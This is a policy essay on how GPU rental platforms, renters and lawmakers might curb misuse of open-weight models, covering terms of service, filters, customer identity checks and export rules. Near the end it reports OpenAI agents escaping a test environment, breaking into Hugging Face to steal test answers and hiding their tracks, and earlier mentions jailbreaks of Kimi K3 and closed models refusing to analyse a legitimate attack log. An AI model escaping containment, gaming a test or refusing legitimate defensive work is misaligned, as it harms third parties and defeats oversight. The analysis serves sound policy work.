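As of October 2026, Google's Cloud Acceptable Use Policy forbids customers from using its services for illegal activity, such as child sexual exploitation, terrorism and serious violence. It also prohibits fraud, phishing, non-consensual explicit images, viruses and spam. Customers "must not allow any third parties or End Users" to do these things either, so a renter who runs a chatbot on Google's machines is responsible to Google for what the chatbot's users do with it.

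The list is broad enough to cover the main harms in this debate, though it covers some of them indirectly. The clause on unauthorised access protects Google's own services and equipment, so someone who attacked a hospital's network from a rented machine would break the general bans on illegal activity and on violating other people's legal rights. There is no entry for biological weapons, and the only mention of weapons is in the extra rules for Google Maps.

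The only clause about AI applies the same policy to agents. In the October 2025 version, the rules for Google Workspace came right after the general list, so Google probably added the clause within the following year. It uses the definition of agents in Google's other terms. Even if that definition excludes an agent that a renter has built on GLM-5.3, the general bans still apply.

Runpod's list of prohibitions is stranger and reads like a rule for an online shop. ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories in Service* (2026), a record in an archive of companies' terms, quotes a clause from the version of Runpod's terms that the archive captured in September. The clause bans "intoxicants of any sort", illegal products, alcoholic beverages, games of chance and pornography, and the list is not exhaustive. Taken literally, it might prohibit a renter from using a model to design wine labels.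 ConductAtlas found this type of clause at 238 of the 343 platforms it tracks, so Runpod may have adapted standard wording without thinking much about language models.

According to ConductAtlas' *RunPod Terms of Service*, users must indemnify Runpod against claims that third parties bring over their use of the service. Runpod caps its own liability to a user at the lesser of what the user paid in the previous six months and $100, which would rent eight H200s from Runpod for less than two and a half hours.

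The cap binds the user, who agreed to the contract, but not a hospital whose network the user attacked. The hospital could still try to sue Runpod, which would then seek the money from the user. The user's promise to reimburse Runpod may be worth a good deal if the user is an established company, but it is probably worth nothing if the user is a fraudster who opened the account under a false name.

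Runpod also bars anyone whose account it has suspended or terminated, "for any reason", from creating a new one, according to a clause quoted in ConductAtlas' *Ban on Re-Registration After Termination*. The ban works only if Runpod can recognise the person, which depends on what it asks for at sign-up.

The chip maker Nvidia also sells cloud services, and its Cloud Agreement has customers accept that the company "does not manage or control" what they upload, store or share, and takes no responsibility for it. NVIDIA's *Service Specific Terms for GDN Cloud Services* (2026) make customers solely responsible for complying with the law and for the terms they set for their own users. The same terms let Nvidia ask customers for evidence of consent and compliance, which it can do without looking at their machines.

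The smaller platform GPUhub deals with generative AI directly. Under its *Custom Instance Agreement*, a user who generates illegal material with AI "shall bear full responsibility" if the material spreads on the internet.

| Platform | Document | What falls on the renter | What the platform may do, or promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | Acceptable use policy, October 2026 | Avoiding illegal activity, fraud, viruses and other listed uses, and not allowing end users to engage in them | May suspend or terminate services |
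| Runpod, as quoted by ConductAtlas | Terms of service, 2026 | Covering third parties' claims, protecting data | Bars people from registering again after suspension, limits its own liability to $100 or less |
| NVIDIA | Cloud Agreement, undated, and GDN terms, April 2026 | Terms for end users, compliance with the law | May ask for evidence of compliance, accepts no liability for content |
| GPUhub | Custom instance agreement, undated | Full responsibility for illegal AI-generated material that spreads online | Promises to monitor exposed content and suspend violators |
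| CoreWeave | Explanatory page, undated | Software, applications and data | Runs the hardware, network and its own software services |

### A right to monitor and a promise to monitor

A platform that reserves a right to monitor can decide never to use it. AWS, for example, says that it "may" run automated checks on Bedrock.

GPUhub goes further and promises to "actively utilize technical means to monitor the content exposed by the customized service". It also agrees to cooperate with monitoring by telecommunications regulators and law enforcement, and to suspend an account immediately when it discovers illegal content.

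GPUhub's promise covers only material that a customer's service exposes, such as pictures on a public website. It doesn't cover a renter who asks a model for malware and copies the reply to a laptop. GPUhub promises this extra check but still leaves full responsibility with the user.

However, Runpod tells customers that it does not actively monitor workloads on Secure Cloud. In its *Data Processing Agreement*, it also promises not to process customers' personal data for its own purposes or decide how that data is processed. Prompts often contain personal data, so scanning them for misuse could well count as processing for Runpod's own purposes and breach the agreement, even if privacy law allowed it.

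A right to suspend matters only after the platform has learned of a violation. Google's policy provides for suspension and termination but does not cover how the company would find out about violations.

How often platforms use these powers matters more than how they word them. Partnership on AI recommends regular transparency reports with aggregated figures on usage and violations, but it directs this advice to developers, hosting services and application developers, again leaving out cloud companies. Google's policy does not commit the company to publishing how many accounts it suspends. Without such figures, outsiders can't tell a rule that a platform enforces every day from one it has never enforced. Information on how the platform learned of each case would be especially useful, since it would show whether the platform finds misuse itself or waits for complaints.

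### Renters who serve end users

A renter who offers a chatbot to the public can monitor it much as the developer of a closed model would. The renter can use a filter, such as Llama Guard, to check each prompt and block it or pass it to the model, then check the model's reply before the end user sees it. The service logs the prompts and replies, along with the account that sent each prompt. If an account repeatedly sets off the filter, an employee can read the log and close the account.

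An honest renter needs this even when running an unaltered model, because end users can try to jailbreak it with prompts worded to get around its refusals. According to the Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), the British security company Mindgard jailbroke Moonshot's Kimi K3 and obtained dangerous information about terrorist plots, cyberattacks, assassinations and biological weapons.

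The filter uses little memory compared with a large model. A filter with eight billion parameters needs about 19 GB, and a machine with eight H200s has about 220 GB to spare when running GLM-5.3.

Reviewing the alarms costs more. Suppose that a service handles 100,000 conversations a day and ten of them are malicious. If the filter catches nine of those ten but also wrongly flags 0.5% of the innocent conversations, it raises about 509 alarms a day:

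9 + (0.005 × 99,990) ≈ 509

Only about one alarm in 57 is real, so someone has to review the alarms to find the real ones. Partnership on AI acknowledges that monitoring takes considerable resources and that smaller organisations can struggle to maintain such safety measures.

The renter is still the right party to sort misuse from legitimate requests, because it knows what its service is for. A question about how a toxin affects the body is routine on a service that advises hospitals on poisoning, but deserves a second look on one that helps people write job applications.

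Some renters will not use filters, because filters annoy legitimate users when they block harmless requests, and a renter may even win customers by advertising a chatbot without any. Terms like Google's give the platform some leverage over these renters by making them responsible for their end users. A platform that receives a complaint can pass it on and tell the renter to deal with the abusive account or lose the machine. The platform can do this without reading any prompts, and the renter's honest customers keep their service as long as the renter acts.

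### Renters who misuse the model themselves

Filters and logs don't help when the renter is the one misusing the model, because the renter can leave out the filter, keep no logs and delete everything afterward. A duty to monitor would in effect require these renters to report themselves, and someone already planning a fraud is unlikely to worry about also breaking the terms of service.

In such cases, holding the renter responsible means punishing them after the harm has occurred. Someone first has to notice the harm, trace it to a rented machine and find out who was behind the account. Even this approach relies on the platform having kept records good enough to identify the account.

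US criminal law at least covers the clearest cases. Johnson (2026) explains in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that people who use software to carry out a criminal scheme can face charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal hacking law. Prosecutors must prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised, which should not be difficult if a renter told GLM-5.3 to break into a hospital's network.

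Kurt Gaudette of the industrial security company Dragos described a similar attack at a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026. He said an AI model led an attacker into the control network of a water facility and made more than 2,800 attempts to get in with guessed or stolen login details, as 葉 reported. A human directed that intrusion, so there was someone with criminal intent to prosecute. When an agent breaks into a system that nobody told it to attack, there may be no such person.

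### The Hawley–Murphy bill

That gap became a political issue in 2026 after a series of incidents at AI companies. In the best-known incident, about 1,200 OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and tried to steal data from Hugging Face and hide their tracks. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the Senate hearing that the reports would read like a criminal indictment if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". But no employee had ordered the attack. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, told Johnson, "I would not be looking at a CFAA charge as the statute exists today".

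Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October, according to Targeted News Service. According to Graham's summary in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (2026), the act would make both operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents. A renter who runs an agent would presumably be its operator.

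By 葉's account, the bill would amend the CFAA in three ways:

- An operator would be liable for knowing that an agent will "recklessly" cause damage or loss through hacking.
- A developer would be liable for failing to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place, if it knew or should have known that the agent was capable of it.
- The US Attorney General and state attorneys general could prosecute operators and developers who commit, attempt or conspire to commit hacking offences under the Act.

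An operator's liability depends largely on what the law requires them to have known. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes Hawley's plan more simply, as liability for reckless design by AI firms and reckless deployment by users. Recklessness usually means ignoring a serious risk that one is aware of, which is easier to prove than knowledge that the agent will cause damage. Suppose a renter gives an agent unrestricted internet access to test the company's own website, and the agent breaks into a supplier's system. A prosecutor could point to the missing restrictions to show recklessness, but the renter would have a reasonable defence if the prosecutor had to prove they knew what would happen.

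That defence weakens as incidents accumulate. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, told Johnson that only the first company to have such an incident could say it did not know its agents might do this. Kajunju meant AI companies, but the same reasoning could apply to a renter whose agent had already broken into something.

A knowledge standard could also discourage monitoring. Logs can prove that a renter was careful, but a cautious lawyer might advise keeping fewer of them because they can also prove that the renter saw the warning signs and carried on. The bill's standard for developers avoids this problem, because a company that "should have known" gains nothing by not looking. If the aim is to get renters to monitor their agents, the same wording would suit operators better than a knowledge standard.

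It is unclear how the developer's part of the bill would apply to open weights. Z.ai could hardly claim not to know about GLM-5.3's hacking ability, since vLLM's guide advertises it. But a court would have to decide whether refusals that any renter can remove count as a reasonable safeguard.

The bill covers only hacking, so fraud, abusive images and biological weapons would remain under other laws. It is also a poor fit for GPU rental platforms, which normally neither develop nor operate the agents on their machines. According to Roll Call, Ohm suggested broader approaches at the hearing: the Federal Trade Commission could treat such incidents as unfair or deceptive trade practices, and victims could sue for compensation under state tort law. Tort law does not always require proof of intent, so it suits careless renters better than criminal law does. Ohm also urged Congress to make AI developers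 strictly liable, meaning liable even without fault.

### When control and knowledge lie with different parties

Buytaert's rule is easy to apply to a company that runs a chatbot, because the company controls the service and can see how people use it. A renter who runs an agent controls its permissions but may not know what it will do with them. The rule still gives a sensible answer, because a renter who could have kept a log or required approval for risky actions controlled how much they knew, and should not benefit from choosing to know less.

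Responsibility is harder to assign to platforms. A platform controls the machine and can switch it off, but it usually doesn't know what the renter is doing. This is partly deliberate, as AWS's account of its own design shows. Customers have good reasons to want a platform that cannot look inside their machines, but if responsibility follows control, a company can reduce its responsibility by giving up control. A developer also gives up control when it publishes its weights, and Buytaert holds it responsible for the decision to publish. By the same reasoning, a platform should be responsible for the decision to build a system it cannot see into, even if the decision was a good one.

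Marketplaces further separate control of the machine from knowledge of the renter. On Runpod's Community Cloud, a third party owns the machine while Runpod manages the account, and Runpod's terms, as recorded by ConductAtlas, state that it "has no responsibility for the actions of Hosts". If a victim traces an attack to the host's internet address and complains, the host can stop the machine but may not know who rented it. Runpod may know who the renter is, but it won't receive the complaint unless the host forwards it. A marketplace that took misuse seriously would therefore require hosts to forward complaints.

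One of Buytaert's examples suggests a limited duty for platforms. In many US states, a bar can be liable for serving a visibly drunk customer who later causes harm. The bar can't control how the customer drives home, but it can refuse to serve another drink, and the bartender can see the customer's condition. A platform can likewise refuse to extend a rental. A credible complaint from a victim or a warning from the police would be the closest equivalent to visible drunkenness. A platform that ignored either and kept renting to the same account would be hard to defend on Buytaert's principle.

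Nobody expects a bar to test every customer's blood, so the comparison doesn't support searching every renter's machine. But bars in the US do check the ages of young-looking customers before serving them, without waiting for signs of trouble.

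## The case for making GPU platforms check their customers

Once a developer has published a model's weights, the GPU rental platform is the last company in the chain that deals with the renter, and usually the only one that can stop the model from running. This is the case for requiring platforms to run a know-your-customer (KYC) check on each renter.

The size of the strongest open-weight models supports this argument. Apart from people using stolen machines, few could run GLM-5.3 without renting GPUs, so checking customers' identities when they rent would cover most people who could misuse it. The check would miss anyone running a small model at home.

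Checking customers would also leave honest renters' prompts alone. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) describes how the research firm SemiAnalysis tested GPU clouds for known security flaws. Closed models refused to help the testers, so they turned to open-weight ones such as Kimi K3. A filter that read their prompts might well have flagged them as attackers, whereas a platform that knew who they were could have let them continue.

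### Four roles for a platform

In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) give the fullest account of what platforms could do. They compare computing companies to airlines, which keep passenger records, verify identities and refuse to board some people. They propose four roles for platforms and assess whether platforms could perform them with the technology available at the time.

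| Role | What the platform does | Feasibility, according to Heim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protects buildings, hardware and networks so that outsiders cannot steal models or data | Feasible against opportunists, but not against well-resourced experts |
| Record keeper | Keeps information on customers and how much computing they use | Highly feasible, and platforms already do much of it for billing |
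| Verifier | Checks who the customer is, what type of job is running and how much computing it uses | Likely feasible for identity and for large jobs, but not for details of code or data |
| Enforcer | Limits or cuts off a customer's access | Highly feasible for an account, but not yet for a particular model |

The securer's role matters least here because nobody needs to steal weights that are free to download. Record keeping matters more, and Heim and colleagues think the law should require it especially where customers may be acting unlawfully, since those customers may not keep adequate records themselves. They would let regulators see general usage figures on request but keep detailed records confidential unless an investigation or court case required them.

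The distinction between verifying and enforcing is also useful, because a platform can cut off a customer at the request of the police without having detected anything itself. It can also take milder steps, such as reducing the customer's computing power during an investigation.

The last row of the table is a problem for MacCarthy's plan to ban particular models. Heim and colleagues found that platforms could not identify a forbidden model without looking at the customer's code or data.

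They were writing about frontier-scale computing, though, where customers run jobs that cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, and they say they want to avoid burdening individuals and small companies. Citing them to support checks on a renter with eight GPUs goes well beyond their argument. Platforms can identify customers and close accounts the same way at any scale, but inferring what kind of job is running may work differently at smaller scales.

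### The comparison with banks

Banks have had to identify their customers for decades. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes a similar scheme for companies that rent out computing power, an idea Microsoft had already endorsed. A platform would collect a company's registration details, identify its directors and beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own or control it), and check this information against government registries. It would also ask in general terms what the computing was for, watch for unexpected changes in usage, and report customers who matched a high-risk profile set by the government.

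The full checks would begin at roughly the amount of computation used to train GPT-4, which Egan and Heim estimate cost $50 million. Renting a machine to run GLM-5.3 for five hours costs about $212, less than a 200,000th of that. Egan and Heim also leave out inference, which means running a finished model and is what most misuse of open-weight models involves. They acknowledge that less advanced models already raise concerns about biochemical weapons and hacking. But they would leave those risks to other safeguards, because a threshold low enough to catch every such model would burden the industry and produce too much information to be useful.

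One of their recommendations does cover small renters. They suggest combining their scheme with an older government plan for cloud customers in general, so that platforms would check everyone lightly and the largest users thoroughly. For someone renting eight GPUs, a light check might mean asking for an identity document and a payment card in the same name.

Banking history suggests how such a scheme could go wrong. According to Egan and Heim, US regulators did not enforce the reporting rules between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. After one bank was fined $500,000 in 1985, reporting rose sharply, but customers also got better at evasion. Because banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, some customers split their money into smaller amounts, a practice known as structuring. Others hid behind shell companies, which exist mainly on paper. Compliance is also expensive.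 Financial institutions in the US spent an estimated $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022.

KYC would tell platforms who their customers are, as it does for banks, but very little about what those customers do. A bank also sees who pays whom and how much, so it can notice that a small café is receiving large transfers from abroad, whereas a platform that rents out a machine sees that the machine ran for five hours.

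### What a check adds without monitoring

Checking customers' identities can deter some misuse even if the platform never looks for it. A renter who has shown a passport knows that the platform can give their name to the police. This should put off people who have a job or a reputation to lose, and those who are curious rather than determined. It will do little to deter a criminal group in a country that doesn't extradite. Nobody knows how large the effect would be.

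Checking customers also gives the platform a record of who rented its GPUs. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sets out how AI developers should respond when a released model turns out to be dangerous. Its main plan excludes open-weight models, but an appendix makes cloud companies responsible for identifying who is running such a model and shutting it down. The appendix compares this to websites that sell illegal drugs, whose operators often stay anonymous while the authorities shut down the servers.

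Suppose someone uses GLM-5.3 on a rented machine to attack a hospital. The hospital's logs show the internet address of the attacking machine, and public registries show which company holds that address. The police ask the company which account was using the machine at the time. If the company verified the account, the police get a name; otherwise, they may get only a throwaway email address and a stolen card number. Customer verification changes only this final step, but without it the investigation could easily end there.

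For this to work quickly, police and platforms need to know whom to call. O'Brien and colleagues recommend a "phone line" between them, along with legal powers to shut off misuse. They admit that tracing an incident back to a platform would take forensic work, and that some cases would be hard to connect to a particular model or customer. For instance, an attacker can relay traffic through other machines.

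Rental records are most useful against hacking and fraud, where the victim has something to trace, and least useful against biological weapons. But if other evidence led the police to suspect someone of making such a weapon, the records could still show that this person had paid for a machine able to run a very large model.

Verified identities would also make it easier to enforce bans on re-registration such as Runpod's. Egan and Heim propose that platforms share information about customers who evade checks, so that someone banned by one company couldn't move to another. US antitrust law may restrict such sharing between competitors, so Egan and Heim suggest legal guidance, or a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the entries their lists have in common without revealing the rest.

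### Putting the check in the GPU

*What If We Enforced AI Model Safety At the Level Of GPUs?*, posted online in 2026, proposes checking the model instead of the customer. A GPU would not load a model that lacked a safety certificate, much as a browser warns people about a website without a valid encryption certificate. The check would probably go into CUDA, the Nvidia software that most AI programs use to run on its GPUs. Since nobody can yet reliably show that a model is safe, the certificate might confirm only that the weights are the developer's originals.

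Unlike KYC, this requirement could stop an abliterated copy from running even on a machine the user owns. But it would also stop every harmless adaptation, so the proposal suggests applying it only to dangerously powerful models, which are also the models many companies most want to adapt.

Website certificates have a limitation that this check would share. A phishing site can obtain a valid certificate, because the certificate shows that the connection is encrypted without verifying the owner's honesty. Likewise, an original copy of GLM-5.3 would pass the check even if the person running it knew how to jailbreak it.

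Detection is also technically difficult, because a GPU processes both AI models and weather simulations as large arrays of numbers. The software would have to recognise which arrays belonged to a powerful model, and a renter with full control of the machine could try to disguise them. The proposal's author has built a prototype using AMD security hardware and regards economic incentives as the bigger obstacle. Nvidia has little reason to limit what its customers can run.

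### The rules so far

US policy on identity checks for rented computing began as a response to hacking, not AI models. In January 2021, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which told the Commerce Department to propose rules for companies that sell "infrastructure as a service", meaning rented computing on which customers run their own software. Under these rules, the companies would have to verify the identity of foreign people who open or hold accounts (Department of Commerce, 2024), but the order itself does not require any platform to do so.

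The department published its proposed rule three years later. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the department that handles export controls, pointed out that other industries already had similar requirements. The text, as reproduced in AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), covers virtual machines, bare metal and even free trials, and sets no minimum amount of computing. Before opening an account for a foreign customer, a US platform would have to do the following:

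- obtain the customer's name, address, email address, telephone number and means of payment
- identify any beneficial owner, including anyone with at least 25% of the company
- verify these identities through documents or other methods
- record the internet addresses from which the customer uses the account, with dates and times

The platform would keep the records for at least two years after the account closed or the customer last used it. These records would give the police almost exactly the trail they need in the hospital example, and the requirement would apply to someone renting eight GPUs for an afternoon.

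The main gap is that Americans are exempt. A platform would have to take reasonable care to verify any customer's claim to be American, so in practice it might check everybody. But once it was satisfied that a customer was American, none of the other duties would apply to that customer.

In March 2025, AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, still listed the rule as proposed, and the department does not appear to have finalised or withdrawn it since. The part of the proposal on reporting foreigners who train large AI models relied on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025. The identity checks rely on an order Trump issued in 2021, so the department could probably still adopt them.

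California nearly required checks on domestic customers as well. SB 1047, an AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required operators of computing clusters to identify any customer using enough computing to train a model covered by the bill. Operators would also have had to ask about the customer's business purpose and be able to shut down that customer's resources promptly. But these rules applied only to clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s, and the models the bill covered cost more than $100 million to train.

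Federal attention then moved to China. US export controls restrict the sale of advanced chips to Chinese companies, but they could rent the same chips in a third country. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, traces the gap to 2009, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded that export rules did not apply to providing computing power through the cloud. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use of chips. The bill is aimed partly at foreigners who rent chips to train dangerous models.

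The Commerce Department acted without waiting for that bill. Its new rule, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to supply a significant amount of computing to a company covered by the rule. The rule covers companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore would count. It exempts the systems that shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts.

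The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule's purpose as preventing companies from getting around the limits on physical exports. The rule mainly concerns data centres outside the US, which must now investigate who owns their customers. Data centres already supplying such companies have 90 days to obtain a licence.

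| Measure | Whose use it covers | Scale | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 13984 (2021) | Foreign customers of US cloud companies | Any | Stopping foreign hackers | Directs the Commerce Department to write rules |
| Commerce proposal (January 2024) | The same, including customers of foreign resellers | Any for identity checks, large for reports on AI training | Stopping foreign hackers, tracking foreign AI training | Proposed |
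| SB 1047 cluster clauses (2024) | Any customer able to train a covered model | Models costing over $100 million | Preventing catastrophic harm from AI | Vetoed |
| Remote Access Security Act (January 2026) | Foreign users of controlled chips | For the Commerce Department to decide | National security | Passed by the House |
| Commerce rule (November 2026) | Companies based in Macau or arms-embargoed countries | Above 12,000,000 total processing performance | Closing a gap in export controls | In force |

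### From 12,000,000 to eight GPUs

The November rule defines a significant amount of computing as more than 12,000,000 in total processing performance (TPP), according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). TPP, a measure of chip speed used in export law, is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers involved.

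An earlier rule makes it possible to convert this into GPUs. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* equates 790,000,000 TPP with roughly 50,000 high-end GPUs, so:

790,000,000 ÷ 50,000 = 15,800 TPP for each GPU

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 759 GPUs

8 ÷ 759 ≈ 1.05%

The machine with eight H200s that can run GLM-5.3 therefore comes to about 1% of the threshold. In a separate rule from January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security lists the H200 among chips with a TPP below 21,000, so eight come to less than 1.4%. Newer chips count for more. Nvidia's B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so eight come to 2.4%, and about 333 would reach the threshold.

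A Chinese company that was a data centre's only such customer could rent 94 machines with eight H200s each, run a copy of GLM-5.3 on every machine, and stay below the threshold. This would cost almost $4,000 an hour at Runpod's prices.

The threshold may still affect smaller customers indirectly, because it applies to the aggregate computing that a data centre, or a group of linked data centres, supplies to companies from the listed places. If that means the combined total for all such customers, as it seems to, a data centre with a hundred small Chinese customers could exceed the threshold and would need to know where each one was based. Morrison Foerster says companies should consider commenting on the threshold and on how the computing is added up. The bureau is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

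A check of this kind would still only establish where a company is headquartered. The November rule is meant to prevent Chinese companies from training and running advanced models on a large scale, and 759 GPUs is a reasonable threshold for that purpose. The rule does not cover a fraudster in Ohio, or a hacker anywhere who rents one machine in their own name, and it does not require anyone to look for signs of misuse. Of the measures in the table, only the 2024 proposal would clearly require identity checks for renting a single machine, and it would exempt Americans.

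The argument for checking the customers of GPU platforms goes well beyond existing law. Like Heim and colleagues, the existing rule treats large amounts of computing as a sign of danger. That makes sense for training a frontier model, which takes thousands of GPUs, but once the trained model is published, a person can run it on eight.

### Cost to small platforms

Checking every customer would cost platforms money and burden small ones most. Egan and Heim expect their scheme to be cheap because it would affect only a few customers of a few very large companies. That reason no longer applies if the checks extend to single machines. i2Coalition, a trade group for hosting and cloud companies, wrote in its response to the Commerce proposal (*Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition*, 2024) that most of its members are small or medium-sized businesses.

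The cost of checking a customer matters less for larger rentals. Suppose an automated identity check costs $2. That is less than 1% of the $212 bill for renting eight H200s for five hours, but more than twice the $0.89 price of renting an RTX 4090 for an hour. Checking the RTX 4090 customer would also achieve little, because they could run the same small model on a gaming computer.

A better rule would require checks only for machines with enough memory to run a strong model. The limit would have to be lower than eight GPUs, because the compressed version of GLM-5.3 fits on four B200s, and regulators would have to revise it as smaller models improved. But structuring would be harder than it is with cash. Dividing $50,000 among six bank accounts doesn't reduce its value, but a large model divided among small machines at different companies runs very slowly because the machines have to exchange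 data for every token.

### Resellers and false identities

A platform may not know who is using its GPUs, because its customer may be renting them out to others. When Nanos and colleagues gained access to one provider's monitoring system through a faulty set-up, the information they could see included resellers' customers. If the police trace an attack to such a provider, its records identify only the reseller.

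The 2024 proposal addresses this by requiring US platforms to ensure that their foreign resellers run identity checks too. A US reseller would count as a provider with its own duties, but could adopt its supplier's programme to save work. These provisions are sensible, though a chain of three or four companies would be only as reliable as the least careful of them. Marketplaces need a similar rule stating whether the marketplace or the machine's owner must check the renter.

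Criminals can also hide their identities by using stolen documents, setting up a shell company, or taking over the account of an honest customer who has already passed the check. Egan and Heim expect such attempts to continue, and they propose that a government team investigate companies and make spot checks. That is realistic for the small number of customers their scheme covers, but not for everyone who rents a machine.

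KYC would therefore work best against people who are careless or new to crime. It makes each attempt harder for professionals, because they need another identity whenever a platform closes their account. It can also mislead investigators, since stolen documents lead first to the person they were stolen from.

### Weak security at GPU clouds

The SemiAnalysis findings raise the more awkward question of whether GPU clouds can be trusted with the information. Between April and July 2026, Nanos and colleagues tested 25 providers in depth, using flaws that were already public, some for more than three years. On some systems they could break out of their own container and take control of the machine it ran on, or read other customers' data. The exposed information belonged to customers including banks, universities, AI labs and one country's national intelligence agency. At one provider, a single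 misconfigured access key gave access to every customer's activity logs.

The providers either confirmed in writing that they had fixed the problems or let the testers verify the fixes. Still, this is a poor record for companies that would have to hold copies of passports under a KYC law. Heim and colleagues rated basic security as feasible for platforms, and many of these flaws were basic, so the problem seems to be how carefully companies run their systems.

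Weak security also makes it harder to trace an attack to the person responsible. If one customer can take control of another's machine, the person who rented that machine may not be behind an attack that comes from it. Investigators would have to treat the name on the account as a lead and look for other evidence before accusing anyone.

Platforms can reduce the danger to customers' documents by storing less. A specialist company could check a customer's passport and tell the platform only that the customer had passed. The 2024 proposal would partly allow this by letting a platform keep a description of a document instead of a copy. Keeping customers out of one another's machines takes more work, but Nanos and colleagues found that platforms that put each container inside its own virtual machine were much safer than those that relied on containers alone. A law that made platforms collect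 identities could reasonably require this separation too.

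## The case against monitoring by GPU platforms

A duty to look for misuse would affect all of a GPU rental platform's customers, nearly all of whom use the machines lawfully. A hospital may run GLM-5.3 over patients' notes, and a manufacturer may use it to check designs it has not yet patented. Many such customers choose an open-weight model because they don't want to send this material to another company. If the platform read their prompts, they would lose much of what they were paying for.

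Reading prompts would also create a security risk. A scanning system would need access to every customer's prompts, so a hacker who took it over could read them too. SemiAnalysis' tests showed that some GPU clouds protect customers' data poorly.

People who argue about "monitoring" often mean different things by it. A platform can check a renter's identity, read telemetry from the GPUs, or read the content of prompts and replies. The objections to reading content are by far the strongest, and some of them don't apply to identity checks.

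### The neutrality argument

In a joint statement, Protect the Stack, the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and a coalition of 56 human and digital rights organisations argue that companies that run basic internet infrastructure should not police content, with rare exceptions. The "stack" is the set of services a website depends on, from internet providers to hosting companies such as AWS.

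The signatories point out that Twitter could block a single tweet, whereas AWS can only deny service to a whole site or account. They were writing about websites, but their complaint fits GPU rental well, because a platform that switches off a rented machine stops everything running on it.

They also warn that outsiders will try to take over any system for cutting off users' access. After Cloudflare, which protects websites from attacks, withdrew its services from a neo-Nazi site, it received far more requests from authoritarian governments to drop human rights organisations. A filter that searches prompts for pathogens could just as easily search for criticism of a president. Once platforms had installed it, a government would only need to order them to change the search terms.

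Monitoring can also block legitimate users by mistake, which is especially concerning when it hurts people with little influence. When Instagram banned accounts that appeared to sell opioids, it also banned PharmacyChecker, which helps patients compare drug prices and sells no drugs. A GPU platform scanning for dangerous chemistry could similarly ban a poison information service.

Other parts of the argument apply less well to GPU rental platforms. Protect the Stack argues that infrastructure companies often have no contact with the people they silence, so the companies can't notify those people or hear their appeals. A GPU rental platform has the renter's email address and can do both, but it has no such contact with the renter's end users.

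Losing access to one platform also matters less when customers can go elsewhere. EFF itself accepts that a company should not claim "infrastructure" status if it isn't crucial to keeping a site online, because EFF's main concern is censorship that leaves people little or no recourse. Someone who loses a Runpod account can rent from one of its many competitors. Switching would be harder if the law made every platform apply the same rules, or if platforms shared lists of banned customers, as Egan and Heim propose.

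The privacy objection to monitoring is stronger for rented GPUs than for hosted websites, because most prompts are private and reading them is more like opening someone's post. The censorship objection is somewhat weaker for GPUs, because most prompts are not published, whereas taking down a website censors the speaker.

Supporters of monitoring reply that breaking into a network is not speech. EFF criticised Cloudflare for dropping Kiwi Farms, a forum, because EFF did not want companies like Cloudflare deciding who may speak online. A GPU platform that stops a machine from attacking a hospital isn't deciding who may speak. The neutrality argument is therefore a weak objection to shutting down that machine, though it remains a strong objection to reading everyone's prompts to find the next attacker.

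### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 Hugging Face discovered that an AI system had broken into part of its network. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the attacker uploaded a malicious dataset that ran code on one of the company's servers, then stole login credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend.

The security team wanted AI models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. They first sent it to leading closed models through commercial APIs, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log contained real attack commands and working exploits. The team then ran GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, on Hugging Face's own infrastructure. It helped them finish in hours what would usually take days, and no credentials or attacker data left the company.

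Hugging Face did not name the models that refused. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies them as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable.

The attackers were OpenAI agents that had escaped from a test environment. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, explains that OpenAI was measuring how well its models could turn known software flaws into working attacks. The models broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous hacking by its models so that it could measure their full ability.

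The incident shows the problem a filter can cause when it judges only the text. A record of an attack contains the same commands as the attack, so a classifier that blocks one will tend to block the other. SemiAnalysis' testers ran into the same problem.

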